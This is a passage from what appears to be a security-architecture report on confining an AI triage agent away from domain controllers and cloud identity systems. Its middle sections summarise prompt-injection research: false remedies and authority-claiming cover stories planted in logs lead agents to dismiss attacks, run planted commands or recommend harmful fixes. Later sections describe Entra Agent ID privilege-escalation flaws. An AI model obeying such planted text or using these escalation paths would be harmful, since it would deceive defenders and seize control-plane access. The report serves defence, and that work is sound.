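Memory images should stay in Tier 0. A domain controller's memory contains secrets that could give an attacker control of every account, so exporting it would make the enclave part of Tier 0. The link does have enough bandwidth to carry the images. Those of four domain controllers with 32 gigabytes of memory each would cross in about 34 minutes, or twice that with a second copy.

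A human can run queries for the agent and obtain almost anything it could have requested itself, including a memory image. The agent describes what it needs, an analyst phones a Tier 0 administrator, and the administrator runs the query from a privileged workstation. If the answer is safe to export, the log collector can send it out with the other records.

Having an administrator run a search for the agent takes minutes during the day and perhaps an hour at night, and a suspicious program may have stopped by then. An attacker who has manipulated the agent could also make it suggest a command that looks like a search but changes a setting. The administrator should therefore write the command from the analyst's description and never copy it from the agent's report.

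The example company exports somewhat more than it first planned, takes snapshots every 15 minutes, and leaves the remaining questions to an administrator. This works if those questions are rare. If the agent needs an administrator for ten alerts every night, the company will come under pressure to give it direct access, though choosing better exports would be safer.

### The dispute over speed and separation

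Some security vendors argue that human decisions are now too slow. Google Cloud (2026) writes that the 22-second hand-off makes "traditional, human-speed triage obsolete". On this view, a defence that waits for someone to answer the telephone will respond too late, and exempting the most valuable machines from automatic response leaves them the least protected.

The opposing position is that a slower response is acceptable where a wrong action would do the most harm. In their guidance on industrial systems, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, both for safety and because an AI system may itself be too slow for a process with strict timing. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. A wrong action on a domain controller, like one on a turbine,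 can stop a whole organisation's work.

Google Cloud's statement is about triage, which the company's agent already does at machine speed, while the agencies are concerned with who may act on the result. The two positions therefore conflict only over whether the agent's verdict should lead to action without human involvement, and the answer may differ from machine to machine.

A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, D the damage that the company avoids by acting now instead of after approval, and W the cost of acting wrongly. Acting at once is better on average if:

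p × D > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + D)

A compromised laptop is the easier case. Suppose a remote-administration tool starts on a salesperson's laptop and the agent concludes that an attacker is using it. If the company isolates the laptop and the agent is wrong, the salesperson loses about an hour of work. If the agent is right, isolating the laptop five minutes sooner might save 99 hours of cleaning up other machines. On these numbers, the company should isolate the laptop whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

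Current systems can reach that standard. Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested their system on eight days of Los Alamos data held out from training, and report that 91% of its detections were real attacks. At that rate, about one isolation in eleven would hit an innocent user, which is tolerable for laptops. Their design requires a human to approve disconnecting a machine, though it carries out other reversible measures automatically. Requiring approval seems too cautious for a laptop, which an analyst can reconnect in a minute.

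The company therefore lets the broker isolate ordinary laptops without approval, but limits how many it can isolate per hour. Without the limit, an attacker who manipulated the agent could have it disconnect all 4,000 ordinary machines.

**A suspicious change on a domain controller** is a much harder case. At 02:31 an unfamiliar account joins the domain administrators' group. An attacker may have taken over the network, or an administrator may be making an emergency repair. If it is an attack, delay could be extremely damaging, because the new account can control every machine in the domain. Breakout time is no reassurance here, since the attacker would already have reached the most valuable systems.

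Isolating the domain controller where the change occurred would probably achieve little. Domain controllers copy changes to one another, often within seconds, and the agent needs about two minutes to see the record and analyse it. By then the other three would recognise the new administrator too.

Isolating all four might stop the attacker from using the account on many machines, but it would also stop most logons throughout the company. If 4,000 people each lose half an hour, a mistaken isolation wastes 2,000 hours. If isolation saved 20,000 hours in a real attack, it would be justified under the formula at any probability of an attack above about 9%, which would support the case for automatic response everywhere.

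The formula covers one alert, however, and leaves out a risk the company would face every day. To isolate domain controllers, the agent would need a way to send commands into Tier 0, and an attacker could then use prompt injection to shut down the company's logons without breaking into a domain controller. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system tests each proposed measure on a simulated copy of the network, partly to avoid cutting off a critical authentication server. A simulation can catch such a mistake, but it would not remove the path into Tier 0.

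The company can get a fast response without that path. A small program inside Tier 0 could remove any account added to the domain administrators' group without an approved change request. It would act within seconds, before the agent could receive the record, and without reading anything the agent writes. An emergency repair might trigger it by mistake, so the administrators need a protected emergency account that the program ignores.

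A fixed program handles only the changes its developers anticipated. An attacker who alters an obscure permission may get past it, and the agent may be the first to notice. The agent then has to wait for a human to respond to its warning, perhaps for 20 minutes at night, while the attacker controls the domain. By accepting that delay, the company avoids a permanent route from the agent to its domain controllers. This is worthwhile as long as the company keeps a Tier 0 administrator on call overnight, because without one the delay could last until morning.

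## Getting the agent's decisions back without opening a way in

The one-way link stops the agent from writing to Tier 0, but the agent's advice may still be unsafe to follow. The link delivers whatever the Tier 0 machines recorded, including some text that outsiders chose. The example company needs a return path that lets it act on the agent's good decisions and limits the harm when an attacker has shaped a bad one.

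### Text that outsiders write into the logs

An attacker can fill in some fields of a company's logs without any access to the logging system, by attempting an attack that the system records. When someone tries to log on, the company's domain controllers record the account name as typed, even if no such account exists. A web server records the address each visitor asked for and the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visitor's browser and that the visitor can set to anything. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) gives two more examples, the contents of web requests and the internet names that machines look up.

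*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a service that logs such text faithfully, as it should, passes it on to every program that later reads the log. Decoys, which are systems that defenders set up for intruders to find, make this worse because an intruder who can write to one can put any text there and expect a defender to read it.

The log collector's signature gives no protection here, because it covers whatever the attacker wrote along with the rest of the record.

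An attacker's text can mislead an agent without looking like an order. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They sent faulty requests that the target logged as errors. Each request contained a false explanation of the error and a harmful remedy, such as returning a program to an older version that had a known flaw. An agent could then recommend that remedy for the problem it was investigating. The attacker needed no special privileges and no knowledge of which model the agent used.

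Commercial prompt-injection filters do badly on logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's filter and an open-source classifier each caught one, and Google's filter caught none. All three recognised the same attacks when Shah showed them without the surrounding log, so the ordinary timestamps and error messages seem to have disguised them.

Removing outsiders' text works better where the agent does not need it. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that does this, and report that it blocked their attacks without making the agents worse at diagnosing faults. Triage is harder because an account name may be the main evidence. As a compromise, the company can have the log collector check each typed account name and send it unchanged if the account exists, or as a keyed hash if it does not. The agent can then still see that someone tried the same unknown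 name on 30 machines. Hashing unknown names also hides passwords typed into the account name field. This approach does not help with program names and command lines, which an intruder on a machine can choose freely.

### How often the text misleads a model

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with four kinds of planted text, three tasks and four levels of defence. Direct orders to ignore the attack never changed how the model classified a record. False claims of authority, such as a fake decision by security staff, made the undefended model label 68% of malicious records harmless.

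Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log and added a verdict succeeded in 96% of undefended cases. The resulting summaries mostly left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it harmless outright, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks. Across all attacks and tasks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the strongest one.

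An agent that can run commands may also run one that an attacker has planted. Shah gave eight models cloud logs to investigate and tools for running commands, with five trials of each attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it word for word in 86.2% of trials. Telling the models to report their findings and fix nothing cut the rate to below 2% for seven of them, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials. Without that instruction, even Sonnet 4.6 ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. These rates overstate the risk for the example company's agent, which has no tool for running commands. Shah notes the same about agents with restricted tools.

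Newer models resist fixed planted text well, but not text that an attacker keeps improving. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite on alerts from a simulated company. Fixed planted instructions made flash-lite close one attack case and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another model write the text and revise it after seeing only the verdict. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that an engineering team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair.

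Within eight attempts, the improving attacker got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks that the model had recognised without planted text. For Gemini 4, the equivalent figure was 17% after one attempt and did not rise within four. That 17% is about four cases out of 24, so the true rate could be quite different, but a current model is clearly not immune to planted text.

An attacker needs some sign of the verdict to improve a cover story. The example company may reveal one, because an intruder who controls several laptops can see which ones lose their network connection.

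Most attackers probably want the agent to dismiss an alert, and no return path can prevent this, because the agent sends nothing back when it dismisses one. Canale limits the damage with a rule that runs before the model and sends the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. The model may close the others only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 handled the other 25 and missed none of them, although it missed four in three later runs. These results support the example company's choice to always send its most serious alerts to a human.

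### Three return paths

The most cautious return path is for a person to read the agent's report and do the work. For Tier 0 actions, an analyst describes what is needed, and a Tier 0 administrator types the command on a privileged workstation. The company handles questions the agent cannot ask in the same way. This process is slow and depends on the judgement of the people involved, but the company allows no other return path for its 40 Tier 0 machines.

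A ticket queue puts the agent's advice into the system that IT staff already use to track their work. Tickets leave a lasting record that several people can read, including the next shift. But a ticket is free text, so an attacker who has manipulated the agent can use it to mislead staff or to send the names of administrators' workstations out of the enclave.

Programs may read the tickets too. Pasquini and colleagues mention agents that start work when a ticket arrives, so one manipulated agent could manipulate another by writing a ticket. A script that carries out any request in a ticket is an action broker with no fixed list of allowed actions. The company therefore accepts only plain text in the agent's tickets and connects no automation to them.

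The action broker is much faster and can check a request in a fixed format and pass it to the ordinary console within seconds. It has to run on a separate machine outside the enclave, because an attacker who took over the agent's machine could otherwise switch off the checks. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar separation, comparing the language model to an untrusted user whose every action the operating system must check. In all four general-purpose agents they examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text.

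| Return path | What the agent sends | What decides | Main weakness | The company uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at a privileged workstation | A report | An administrator | A misled administrator can do anything | Tier 0 machines |
| Ticket queue | Free text | Whoever takes the ticket | Text may mislead staff or other programs | Advice that can wait |
| Action broker | One of 32,000 fixed messages | Fixed checks, plus a person for some requests | A permitted action on the wrong machine | Ordinary machines |

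Canale's simulation gives some idea of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. When a human reviewed every alert, the simulated team contained 32 attacks, took a median of 28.7 minutes to do so, and had 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment cut the median to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but it contained only 17 attacks, and 2 of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. This favours automatic action where a mistake would do little harm and human review elsewhere.

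### The size of a message

The example company's broker accepts eight actions. It can isolate a machine, reconnect it, log off its users, start a malware scan, or collect one of four things: a list of running programs, a list of open network connections, a list of logged-on accounts, or a fresh copy of the machine's logs. Each request names one action and one of the 4,000 ordinary machines:

8 × 4,000 = 32,000 possible messages

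log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits

A bit is one choice between two possibilities, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. Suppose the broker instead accepted a command of 200 characters, with 95 printable characters to choose from at each position:

200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits

That is about 10³⁹⁵ possible commands. Nobody can check in advance what all of them would do, but the company's staff can work out the worst result of each of the eight actions in an afternoon.

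An attacker could still send a longer message in pieces. If the broker accepts 20 requests an hour, the choice of action and machine can carry about 300 bits an hour, and the timing of the requests can carry some more. A 200-character command would take 88 requests, or more than four hours. The attacker would also need a program already running outside the enclave that watched the requests and reassembled the message.

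A request to isolate the payroll server takes as few bits as a request to isolate the accounts workstation in the 02:14 alert, but it can do more harm. The broker therefore isolates workstations and laptops by itself, up to its hourly limit, but asks a person for approval before it isolates a server. It also asks before it reconnects any machine, because an intruder would want to undo an isolation.

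The company lets the agent attach only a six-digit alert number, which adds at most 20 bits and lets a person look up the records. The agent's explanation of its reasons goes into a ticket. Adding a field for the explanation would bring back the free text that the fixed format removed, and the broker's software would have to process it.

### Keeping the 40 machines out of the broker's reach

The broker's target list names each of the 4,000 ordinary machines. A rule that allowed every machine except the 40 would include a new domain controller until someone added it to the exceptions. With a list of permitted machines, a forgotten update usually leaves the broker unable to act on a new laptop. But ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that outdated permitted lists may also give agents access they should not have. In the example company, this could happen if an ordinary server became a backup server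 for Tier 0 and stayed on the list. The company should compare the list with its Tier 0 inventory whenever either one changes.

The list is not enough by itself, because the broker's software enforces it. If the broker held a credential that worked on all 4,040 machines, an attacker who found a flaw in the broker could bypass the list and use the credential directly on a domain controller. The broker would then belong to Tier 0, regardless of what its list allowed. Its credential therefore works only on the ordinary console, which does not cover the 40 machines, so bypassing the list or stealing the credential does not give an attacker access to a domain controller.

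The broker must also identify each machine by the fixed number the console assigned to it. If it used a network name, an attacker who could change the company's name records might point a permitted laptop's name at a domain controller.

Some actions can harm Tier 0 without touching it. If the broker could tell every ordinary machine to block a network address, a manipulated agent could have them block the four domain controllers, and nobody at those machines could log on normally. The company therefore leaves this action off the list. It also leaves off disabling user accounts, because the broker would need permission to change records on a domain controller. An administrator disables accounts by hand instead.

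### A test of a fixed action list

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes a system of this kind that Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built and tested. XDR (extended detection and response) is security software that collects records from many sources and can also act on the machines. Their system does not use a one-way link, but it likewise treats the language model's output as untrusted.

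The assumed attacker controls at least one source of logs and wants the model to obey instructions in a log line, recommend an action against a harmless machine, or reveal sensitive log content in its reply. This attacker has not taken over the central management server, the model or the operators' workstations.

One of the system's two layers is a proxy between the triage software and the language model. It uses NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for putting checks around a model. Before a log excerpt reaches the main model, the proxy uses a model to check whether the excerpt only describes an attack or contains instructions from the attacker. It similarly checks the main model's reply for personal details and information about the network. The proxy also rejects requests unrelated to security.

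The other layer limits the model to six kinds of action: block a network address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the management server has prepared. The model chooses an action and supplies a detail, such as the address or file name, but it cannot write commands. The server checks that the action is on the list and that the detail has the right form, then inserts the detail into a ready-made command. Before sending the command, the server checks it against a list of permitted programs and searches it for characters that could add a second command.

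Koutidis and colleagues tested the proxy on 200 hostile and 1,000 harmless log lines, using a 14-billion-parameter open model on one Apple computer. They took the hostile text from three public collections of prompts meant to make models misbehave and embedded it in log lines. They disguised 50 of these lines, for example by using look-alike letters or encoding the text.

| Set-up | Hostile lines caught | Harmless lines blocked | Median time |
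|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 s |
| Model with proxy | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s |
| Proxy with a fixed filter for disguised text | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 s |
| Small model that passes only suspicious lines to the proxy | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 s |

Most of the delay comes from three sequential calls to a model. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the proxy is too slow for work such as checking logons, but acceptable where a person approves the result. Another 14 seconds would hardly matter in the example company's seven-minute response.

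The proxy probably protects less well against a careful attacker than its detection rate suggests. Most of the hostile lines came from general collections of forbidden requests, whereas the cover stories in Canale's tests read like normal operational notes. The proxy also missed 10 of the 50 undisguised lines from one collection because it classified them as ambiguous.

The main model never sees an excerpt that the proxy blocks, so an attacker could hide evidence of an attack by deliberately putting an obvious instruction in a log line. A company that uses such a filter should therefore send every blocked record to an analyst. If the proxy also blocks 0.1% of harmless records, an operations centre with 10,000 alerts a day would have about ten extra records to read.

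To test the layer that limits actions, Koutidis and colleagues ran three simulated attacks and fed 54 alerts to the system, which proposed 41 actions. In a password-guessing attack, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. In an attack that opened a remote command session, it proposed stopping a program but took the program's identifier from the wrong field. In an attack that misused a valid account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address four times when it should have proposed disabling the account. Proposed actions appeared 19 to 58 seconds after their alerts.

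Koutidis and colleagues say the system kept both kinds of mistake from causing harm. Their evidence is limited because they had set every action to wait for manual approval, and the system carried out none. The wrong identifier had an invalid form, so the check would have rejected it. The four requests to block an address were permitted actions with valid details, and they would have been harmless only because the address did belong to the attacker.

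This leaves a gap in the defence against the attacker's second goal, triggering an action against a harmless machine. Checking the form of an address does not show whether it belongs to an attacker or to a domain controller. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of action and detail remains open to attack. Their list of actions is short, but the details make the messages much longer than 15 bits. An ordinary network address takes 32 bits, and a file name can hold nearly as much free text as a command. The example company's broker accepts no such details, so it can do less.

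The study is also limited to records from ordinary computers and web services, not industrial equipment, though Koutidis and colleagues suggest the design would suit that too. It treats each request separately, so it does not test attacks spread over several log lines. The list mostly covers containment, so repairs such as installing an update would need a longer list or a person.

### Approval by a person who may be misled

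A common objection is that human approval may not add much protection. People get tired and approve by habit, and an attacker's story can fool a person as well as a model. Pasquini and colleagues designed their false remedies to look like common, valid fixes for this reason.

The experimental evidence is discouraging. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these excessive actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Another group could set standing rules first. They mostly chose "ask me", received fewer prompts, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. The comparison is loose because that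 group saw a different selection of actions, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful.

Software practitioners have similar trouble. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up reviewing an agent's work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and shortcomings in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched off the review prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the action would do.

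None of these people were security analysts deciding whether to isolate a server, and professionals may do better. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) did study 167 security analysts, some of whom saw an agent's verdicts on suspicious emails. The agent judged all of those emails correctly, so the trial could not show whether the analysts would have caught a mistake.

One reply to the objection is to add a check that does not depend on the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend agreement among several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well for high stakes. Agreement among agents is weak evidence if all of them read the same planted text, so a check that uses different evidence is stronger. When the agent asks to isolate the accounts workstation, for example, a fixed program outside the enclave can count the failed and successful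 logons in the ordinary machines' own logs and confirm that the burst happened.

Two approvers help only if they judge separately. If each would wrongly approve 40% of bad requests and their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If both read the same persuasive report, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and could together approve close to 40%. The company therefore shows the second approver the records before the agent's explanation, and does not reveal what the first approver decided. It requires two approvers only for requests that could stop many people's work, because two approvers take longer.

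The approval screen should show the original record beside the agent's advice. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that interfaces show which field each piece of text came from, and that a model cite specific fields whenever it calls something harmless. The screen must fetch the records itself, because an attacker who controls the enclave could alter what the agent displays. For Tier 0 records, it can check the log collector's signature, which the enclave cannot forge. It should also mark the fields that outsiders can write to. If a record lists a tool as authorised by an engineering team, the approver has to check with the team, since the record may contain the same cover story that fooled the agent.

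Giving approvers more information can make their decisions worse if they don't have time to read it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also describes the opposite problem, permission prompts that give no context. The company's approval screen shows the action, the machine, what will stop working, and the few records that triggered the alert, and approvers can open the rest.

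The company can also monitor how carefully approvers review requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when people spend less time on each review but approve the same share of requests. It suggests moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. The company could also mix in a few requests it knows are wrong and count how many the approvers accept, provided the broker recognises these tests and never carries them out.

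If all this fails and someone approves a bad request, the broker can still carry out only one of its eight actions on an ordinary machine. If it wrongly isolates a payroll server, the company loses some hours of work until an analyst reconnects it. No such limit applies when an administrator acts on the agent's advice from a privileged workstation. For changes to Tier 0 that begin with the agent, the company therefore requires a second administrator to examine the original records on the Tier 0 side before anyone types the command.

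## Blocking the agent in cloud identity systems

The example company's synchronisation server copies the company's accounts to a cloud directory, Microsoft Entra ID, which checks logons to email, file storage and most of the company's online software. Anyone who controls the directory controls those services, so it belongs to the control plane, Microsoft's wider successor to Tier 0. The directory runs on Microsoft's servers, where the company cannot install a data diode. Administrators, employees and programs all reach it over the internet.

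What an AI agent can do in Microsoft's cloud directory depends on whether it has an identity there and on the roles and permissions administrators have given that identity. Microsoft's software checks these, so the separation has the weaknesses of any limit enforced by software. An organization's own firewall can stop the agent enclave from connecting to the directory, but not someone who has stolen the agent's credential and uses it from somewhere else.

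### Agent identities and service principals

Each organisation has a separate part of Entra ID, called a tenant. Programs log on to a tenant through a service principal, an identity for a program instead of a person. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by Silverfort, which sells identity security software, explains that registering a program creates an application object, which describes the program, and a service principal, which holds its roles.

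Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own identities. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). An agent identity is a special kind of service principal with no password or key of its own. The credential belongs to a blueprint, a template from which an organisation can create many agent identities.

Compass Security, a security testing company, describes how such an agent logs on. The blueprint uses its credential to get a token for one agent identity. The agent identity then exchanges that token for another that gives access to the service the agent needs. Anyone who obtains the blueprint's credential can therefore act as any agent created from that blueprint. A blueprint can also belong to another organisation's tenant. For example, when a company buys an agent from a vendor, the blueprint can belong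 to the vendor's tenant, and the vendor then keeps the credential.

A company may acquire agent identities without planning to. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025) reports that Microsoft enables them by default in every tenant. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a web page tracking newer changes to the same documentation, notes a setting that lets any user in the tenant create a blueprint. It also reports that in September 2026 Microsoft began automatically moving agents built with Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, to agent identities.

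Administrators can restrict all these agents with Conditional Access, the part of Entra ID that decides whether to allow a logon. Microsoft says a policy can block every agent identity or allow only specific ones. Such a policy stops agents from logging on but does not stop people from creating them. It also requires an additional licence.

When an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, Conditional Access evaluates the user, so a policy aimed at agent identities does not apply. If a Global Administrator lets an agent work on their behalf, a block on all agents will not stop it. The company has to forbid its administrators from using agents this way and write policies for the administrators' own accounts.

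### Roles and permissions that agents cannot hold

Microsoft does not let anyone assign the most powerful directory roles to an agent. These include Global Administrator, which can manage everything in Entra ID, Privileged Role Administrator, which can give roles to others, and User Administrator, which can manage users and reset some administrators' passwords. Microsoft's reason is that such powers "assume a human administrator with careful intent". Agents also cannot join the groups that organisations use to assign directory roles, so they cannot gain the same powers that way.

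Microsoft's June 2026 list has 84 roles that an agent may hold. Most cover a single product, such as Teams or printers, but Microsoft labels three of them "privileged" in its catalogue of roles. Two of these, Global Reader and Security Reader, are read-only.

The third, AI Administrator, deserves more caution. *MC1245636*, a Microsoft notice, describes March 2026 changes that expanded the role's power over agents and their credentials, and Compass Security found that someone with the role could add credentials to blueprints. An agent with this role might therefore be able to take over other agents that have more access than it does. Compass Security also warns about Windows 365 Administrator, a role that manages virtual desktops but can also manage security groups.

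As of June, Microsoft's list barred agents from holding custom roles, which an organisation assembles from individual permissions. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, agents can now hold custom roles but still cannot hold the privileged administrator roles. A company that creates a custom role for an agent has to check for itself what the combined permissions allow.

Microsoft applies a second block to permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Entra ID and Microsoft 365. A list Microsoft published during the preview names 59 blocked permissions, which even an administrator cannot grant. They include permissions to change role assignments, reset passwords, and enable or disable accounts. The block prevents some useful responses to an alert as well as dangerous ones, but the example company had already withheld those responses from its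 agent.

The list also blocks some read-only permissions, including those for everyone's chat messages and the recovery keys for encrypted disks. Read-only access can still expose a secret that gives further access.

### Silverfort's test of the management role

Microsoft created a role called Agent ID Administrator for managing agents. According to the documentation, the role covers only agents and their blueprints. But in February 2026, Silverfort found that a person with the role could become the owner of any service principal in the tenant, add a credential to it and log on as it. In Silverfort's demonstration, an account with only this role took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role.

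Microsoft had built agent identities on ordinary service principals, and Silverfort believes the cause was a check that did not distinguish between the two. The same attempt on application objects failed.

The flaw gave everyone who managed agents control-plane privileges, probably without their employers realising. The administration website did not mark the Agent ID Administrator role as privileged, so some companies may have assigned it with little thought. An agent could not use the flaw to promote itself, because the role is not among those Microsoft lists for agents.

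About 99% of the customer tenants Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal, and just over half used agent identities. Few had assigned the vulnerable role. The 99% figure is believable even though these customers are not a random sample, because almost any large company has some program with extensive rights.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft had repaired it in every tenant by 9 April. The same step now produces a "Forbidden" error, according to The Hacker News. Customers did not have to install anything, which is an advantage over software they run themselves. But they could not repair the flaw themselves during those 39 days, although a company that knew about it could have removed the role from its staff.

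### Compass Security's test of the permission list

In June 2026 Compass Security tested whether the list of blocked permissions was complete by trying to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to an agent identity. Entra ID refused 97 and allowed 944. Compass Security rates six of the 944 as dangerous or relevant to Tier 0.

One of the six permissions lets its holder change applications, including adding credentials to them, although Microsoft blocks a similar permission because it grants that kind of power. Another lets its holder assign directory roles. In a demonstration, Compass Security assumed an attacker had captured the account of a blueprint's owner. The attacker could then act as the agent and use its permission to make the captured account a Global Administrator.

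None of the six appears on the list Microsoft published during the preview, so the software seems to have correctly enforced an incomplete list. Such gaps are hard to avoid because Microsoft has to anticipate every permission that could lead to control of the tenant, including those it adds later.

An agent holds none of these permissions until an administrator grants them, so most agents are probably not dangerous in this way. But an administrator may assume Entra ID will refuse anything harmful and approve a request without reading it. The company can instead keep its own short list of permissions agents may have and refuse all others, as it does with the action broker's requests.

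Compass Security also found no limits on the roles an agent could hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, including Owner, which gives full control of the resources it covers. If the example company ran a domain controller on an Azure virtual machine, an agent with the Owner role over that machine would be in Tier 0, even with no directory role.

An agent can inherit permissions through its blueprint, and Compass Security found that these do not appear on the agent identity itself. An agent that seems to have no permissions may therefore have several, so a reviewer has to check both the blueprint and the blueprint's own service principal in the tenant.

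The research took about two weeks, covered a product that was changing quickly, and left out Conditional Access, which might have blocked some of the attacks. Microsoft does not appear to have announced any change to the six permissions since then. A company should test those permissions in its own tenant before relying on the block.

### Exporting the logs to a separate tenant

The example company avoids most of these problems by giving its triage agent no identity in the live tenant. The agent still needs the directory's logs. After the 02:14 alert, for instance, it should check whether the help-desk account had also logged on to cloud services from an unfamiliar location.

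The nearest cloud equivalent of a one-way link is to export the logs to a separate account or tenant and give the agent rights only there:

1. Entra ID records a logon or a change to the directory.
2. An export service sends a copy to a store in the separate tenant, where it has permission to add records.
3. A collector outside the enclave reads the store, filters out secrets and passes the records to the enclave's SIEM.
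4. The agent searches the SIEM.

The exporter can write to the store in the separate tenant, but no identity in that tenant has any rights in the live one. An attacker who took over the store could read the records but could not use that access to change the live directory.

This arrangement is weaker than a data diode because an administrator could reverse it in a minute, for example by inviting an identity from the separate tenant into the live one and giving it a role. The company should treat everyone who can change the export settings as part of the control plane, and raise an alarm when someone creates a link between the tenants.

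A separate store in the live tenant would be easier to set up, but the agent would need an identity in the live directory to read it. Even if that identity started with almost no rights, an administrator could grant it more by mistake. A separate tenant avoids this risk because the live directory contains no agent identity.

The separate tenant also protects the records from an intruder who becomes a Global Administrator in the live tenant. The intruder could stop the export, but that role would not let them delete records that had already arrived. The company can detect a stopped export with the heartbeat alarms it uses for domain controllers.

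The exported logs may need extra information to identify agents. During the preview, Microsoft warned that audit logs did not distinguish agents from other identities, so an agent's action looked like any other service principal's. Microsoft suggested looking up the identity in the live directory, but the triage agent cannot do that, so the company regularly exports a list of its own agent identities with the logs. Microsoft may have fixed this since, but the list takes little effort to produce.

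### Read permission on the live directory

The company could instead give the agent a read-only role. Three of the roles Microsoft allows for agents would work. Reports Reader lets the agent see logon and audit reports, Security Reader lets it see security information more generally, and Global Reader lets it see everything a Global Administrator can. Reports Reader is the safest choice for triage because it reveals the least.

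| | Exported copy in a separate tenant | Read role in the live directory |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | Records the company has exported | Live reports and, with a wider role, current settings |
| Whether an account is still an administrator | Only as of the last record or snapshot | The current answer, with a suitable role |
| The agent's identity in the live tenant | None | One, which could receive more rights |
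| What a stolen agent credential opens | The copy | The live directory, for reading |
| What would let the agent write | A new identity or link in the live tenant | One mistaken role or permission |

A malformed search is less of a risk in Entra ID than on a domain controller. Entra ID already answers requests from the internet, and Microsoft updates it for all customers, so letting one more program read it adds little risk. With read access, the agent could also answer some questions that it can't answer when it only receives data over a one-way link.

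The main danger is a mistaken grant, such as a second role that someone gives the agent to solve an urgent problem and forgets to remove. Compass Security's results suggest that Entra ID would not always block such a grant.

The example company chooses the exported copy and adds a snapshot, taken every 15 minutes, of who holds each directory role. A program inside the control plane produces the snapshot, so the agent never queries the control plane. For a small company without the staff to run a second tenant, the Reports Reader role is a reasonable compromise, provided someone regularly checks that the agent has no other roles or permissions.

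### Amazon and Google

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud support much the same arrangement. Organisations usually divide their AWS systems among several accounts, and AWS can deliver activity records from all of them to storage in one account reserved for logs. Google Cloud groups resources into projects and can route logs from across an organisation to a separate project. In both cases, the agent needs rights only in the account or project that holds the copied logs.

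Both providers also let a customer set a limit that overrides an agent's other permissions. Amazon's service control policies restrict what identities in an account can do, even if their own permissions allow more. These policies do not restrict the organisation's management account, so the agent should have no identity there. Google's deny policies override permissions an administrator has granted elsewhere.

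The customer has to write these rules and decide which actions are dangerous. The rules can be stricter than Microsoft's built-in block, but they give no protection until the customer writes them.

### Security agents inside the control plane

Some vendors instead put a security agent inside the control plane. Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent works within Entra ID and looks for gaps in its logon policies. Microsoft's mid-2025 release notes describe a setting that stops the agent from creating report-only policies, which record what they would have blocked without blocking it. Unless a customer uses that setting, the agent can write to the system that controls who may log on.

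People who write such policies normally hold the Conditional Access Administrator role, which Microsoft labels privileged. That role is not on the June list of roles available to agents. Microsoft's own agent can therefore do this job, but a customer could not give its own agent the usual role for it.

Microsoft argues that these agents find problems people miss. ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features* reports the company's claim that its agent helps identity teams spot over 200% more missing baseline policies. The claim comes from Microsoft's own study, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, since an increase from one policy to three would also be 200%. Still, a program that checks every policy each day plausibly finds more gaps than a busy administrator, and a missing policy can leave an account open to attack for months.

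Customers also already trust Microsoft to run the directory. An agent that Microsoft operates there doesn't require them to trust another company and sends no logs to another provider, so in that respect it is safer than an outside vendor's agent with the same rights.

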